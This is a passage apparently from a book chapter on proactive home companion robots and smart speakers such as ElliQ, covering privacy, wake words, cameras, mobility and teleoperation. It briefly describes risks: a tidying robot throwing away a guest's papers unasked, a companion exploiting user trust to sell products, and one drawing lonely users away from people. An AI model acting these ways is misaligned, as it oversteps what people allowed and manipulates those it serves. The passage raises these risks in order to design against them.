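Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ for people over 60 who live alone or spend most of the day alone, and doesn't sell it as a family device. Broadbent and colleagues found it most suitable for people in this group who also don't consider themselves socially active. According to WAMC, officials in one New York county assessed how lonely applicants were before matching them with a robot, and excluded people with dementia. The 80% therefore applies to people likely to welcome a talking companion, and is little evidence of how Owen or Nell would feel.

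When people who live alone have visitors, the problems of a shared room return. One user complained to Fortune (2023) that ElliQ interrupts conversations whenever somebody says its name. The company chose a name that is rare in English to avoid such false accepts, but users are likely to say it when they talk about the robot, especially when showing it to a friend.

### Which findings carry over

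Some findings about smart speakers should apply to any device that talks in a room. Others depend on who lives in the home or what the device can do. The table shows how much each finding is based on measurement.

| Finding about speakers | What changes with a companion | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Few moments call for a remark, so even a good gate makes many unwanted ones | Little. A camera may help the gate recognise a bad moment, but it won't make good ones more common | Inferred from the arithmetic |
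| People on their way out refuse a conversation | Probably nothing, and a device that reacts to movement will often catch them at the door | Measured with a speaker in dormitories, inferred for robots |
| Everyone in the room hears a personal message | A screen or a gesture can replace some speech | Measured dislike in a laboratory, inferred for homes |
| Advice about healthy habits can feel patronising | It may be more welcome from a companion that people accepted for that purpose | Interviews about drawings, and a survey of ElliQ users without a control group |
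| The person who sets up the device decides for the others | A camera or an arm gives that person's choices greater consequences | Interviews about smart homes, inferred for robots |

### Asking without a sound

An agent with a body can signal to someone by moving, without speaking. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that ElliQ's maker compares it to a pet that notices someone entering the room, because its movements show that it is paying attention before a conversation begins. If a robot turned towards Ruth while Petra was talking, Ruth could ignore it, or look up and ask it why.

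A silent gesture could be useful in the oven example, where a spoken question was never the best choice because it would interrupt three people. Suppose a turn of the head does the three of them half a unit of harm in total, and works as well as a spoken question when the oven should be turned off. The agent should then ask silently whenever it is between 14% and 69% sure. The gesture only works if somebody sees it, so it would fail if Owen were at the sink with his back to the robot.

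Most participants in the London laboratory study liked the robot's silent warning, which is some evidence for having robots move before they speak. The researchers didn't test whether people at home would accept more interruptions from such a robot. The best direction of approach, and how long a robot should look at somebody before it speaks, may also differ between a quiet living room and a crowded kitchen.

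A device's movement can serve as a request to speak only if it comes before the device starts speaking. According to TechSpot, the parts of OpenAI's speaker would move to show that it is responding, which may be too late for anyone who wanted to finish a sentence.

People could read too much into where a robot is facing. If its head is turned to the wall, they may assume it isn't listening, although its microphones work equally well in that position. A robot can use gestures to show whom it is addressing, but it needs a separate signal to show what it is recording.

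### A camera has no wake word

A microphone can wait for one particular sound and discard the rest, but a camera that looks for chances to help has no equivalent cue, because any scene might contain such a chance. The camera also picks up things that people didn't choose to mention. Petra may say nothing about her marriage, but a camera could record that she has been crying, or that a letter from a solicitor is next to her plate.

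Intuition Robotics says ElliQ uses its camera only to detect that somebody is near, apart from video calls and selfies, and doesn't record its users. But the company's code of ethics, which *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reprints and analyses, says that an AI should be aware of whom it is speaking to and whether others are present. For example, ElliQ shouldn't discuss medication in front of a guest. Detecting that somebody is near isn't enough to tell a guest from the owner, so the robot would need other evidence, such as voices, to be this discreet.

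A relative may be uneasy whatever the camera does. Worrell's son, who was staying with her at the time, said in OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) that his only concern was that the company was collecting data on everything that happened in the room, including when his mother slept. He was a bystander in her home, as Petra is in Ruth's.

Frik and colleagues' survey found that people mind data sharing more with microphones than with cameras. The survey didn't cover a companion that watches a room to make suggestions, so we can only guess how guests would react to one.

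### When the device changes rooms

Broadbent and colleagues list ElliQ's inability to move as a limitation, because people can talk to it only where it stands. But this also helps protect visitors' privacy. A visitor who wants to phone her lawyer without the device nearby can leave the room, and ElliQ can't follow her.

She couldn't be so sure with a portable speaker. In the reports about OpenAI's device, people carry it from the laundry room to the kitchen and later leave it in a bedroom to play music. If Nell took it upstairs last night, it may now be on the landing outside the spare room. A robot on wheels could get there by itself. Either device's microphone could end up within range of a private call without anyone intending harm.

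Settings that depend on the room would have to change as the device moves. A household might agree that the device may speak up in the kitchen, where people expect it, but only answer requests anywhere else. The device would need to know where it is, and to only answer requests when it doesn't. It should never drive into a bedroom or bathroom unasked, except perhaps to look for someone who may have fallen. These are inferences from how visitors react to fixed devices, and a trial in real homes could easily show that other rules work better.

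### Mistakes with hands

An agent in a speaker can operate only the devices the household has connected, and most of those have a few known functions, so Ruth can go through the list and decide which ones it may use unasked. A robot with hands can handle almost anything within reach, so no list of permitted devices will cover what it might do.

Suppose Petra has spread her divorce papers over the floor of the spare room. A robot that tidies up unasked could stack them, which would be annoying, or put them in the recycling, which might be impossible to undo after collection. The robot may classify both as tidying. It could also ruin a woollen jumper by washing it at 60 degrees, and telling her afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

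The rule from the chapter on automatic actions, to ask unless people can easily reverse the action, becomes stricter for such a robot. It could act without asking only if it can reverse the action itself, such as moving a chair that it can put back. It would have to ask before throwing away, washing, heating or cutting anything. The models in SmartBench often failed to identify which device was causing a problem, even when given the state of every device in writing. A robot would have to identify the cause from camera images, and some of the objects in them may belong to a guest.

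Moving around is itself an action, and a robot that crosses Owen's path while he carries a pan of boiling water is harder to ignore than a remark. A humanoid should therefore be slower to start moving than a speaker is to start talking, even when there is good reason to think its help is welcome. This recommendation is based on the harm a collision could do, not on studies of homes with humanoids.

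### A companion that is hard to refuse

People tend to do what a robot suggests. Broadbent told Demaitre about an experiment that randomly assigned people to a robot or a tablet, with the same instructions for relaxation and physical exercise. Those with the robot were more likely to follow the instructions, and users rated the robot as more competent. The random assignment and identical instructions make this among the firmer findings about embodied companions.

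A robot's influence over people is welcome when it gets them to stretch or phone a friend. The experiment didn't test suggestions that benefit the maker, but a body that makes people more willing to exercise might also make them more willing to buy something. ElliQ's code of ethics says that users often trust and follow the robot's unprompted recommendations, so their own wishes should govern its initiative where possible. The code also rules out using the relationship to sell them more products, and it limits how often the robot may approach them in a day but doesn't give a number.

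Two of the seven authors who analysed the code work for the company, and their paper examines documents, so it can't show how closely the robot follows them. Still, a daily limit is a sensible rule for any companion. Without one, a companion could talk to a lonely person more and more because that person is willing to answer.

Attachment may also make refusal harder. The company analysed more than 100 relationships between people and their ElliQs and, according to Saslow, found that most users confided in the robot as a close friend, a therapist or even a life partner. Early on, Worrell corrected a firefighter who called her robot "her". When a storm later cut off the power and the robot slumped forward, she said it broke her heart.

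Even so, another owner, 88-year-old Anthony Niemiec, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he sometimes has to tell the robot to leave him alone for a while. Fond users may plausibly agree to more than they want, as Cha and colleagues suspected of their students, but nobody in these accounts measured whether they do.

A companion robot can also replace human company. One woman in a New York residence told WAMC that she had skipped bingo night to stay home and chat with her ElliQ, which she liked better than the people she played with. Allison Marziliano, a loneliness researcher interviewed for the same report, warned that such a robot could harm the social life of someone who is extremely lonely. But 56% of survey respondents said ElliQ helped them connect with others. The robot could help some people connect while leading others to withdraw, and an average would not show those who withdrew.

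The number of interactions per day can't distinguish between these outcomes, because it rises when a woman stays in to talk to her robot. To find out whether its companion was meeting a need, a maker could count visits, outings and calls to friends. Berlinger and colleagues read the company's code as rejecting any measure of success that puts time with the robot ahead of time with people. Skuler's figure of 41 interactions a day is slightly at odds with that principle, although he also told the visitors that he cared most about what people talked about.

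The companion's personality also makes it harder for a family to get rid of than a plain speaker. If Nell confides in the companion and Owen can't stand it, a request to switch it off becomes a quarrel over something Nell considers a friend.

### The person behind the robot

Remote access lets someone outside the home see inside. On Astro, a caregiver might use it to check on a parent after a fall. Petra may worry more about a relative of Ruth's who can look around the house than about a stranger at a company, because the relative may know her husband.

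With a humanoid like NEO, the outsider can be an employee who controls the robot's arms. A person is more likely than the robot's software to recognise that the papers on the floor matter, but has to look at them to do so. The operator also sees the room live and can move the robot through it, whereas the reviewers who transcribed Alexa recordings heard short clips after the event.

Visitors may not know that a person is operating the robot. The six people in the South Korean Wizard of Oz study thought their assistant was software, even though they had agreed to take part in research. A guest who sees a robot folding towels has even less reason to suspect an operator.

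The owner's permission for a remote operator to connect doesn't amount to consent from everyone else at home. The robot should show clearly, on its body and for the whole session, that a person is controlling it, and anyone present should be able to end the connection. It should also bring in an operator only when someone asks. If it isn't sure how to tidy the spare room while a guest is visiting, it can wait until the guest has gone home.
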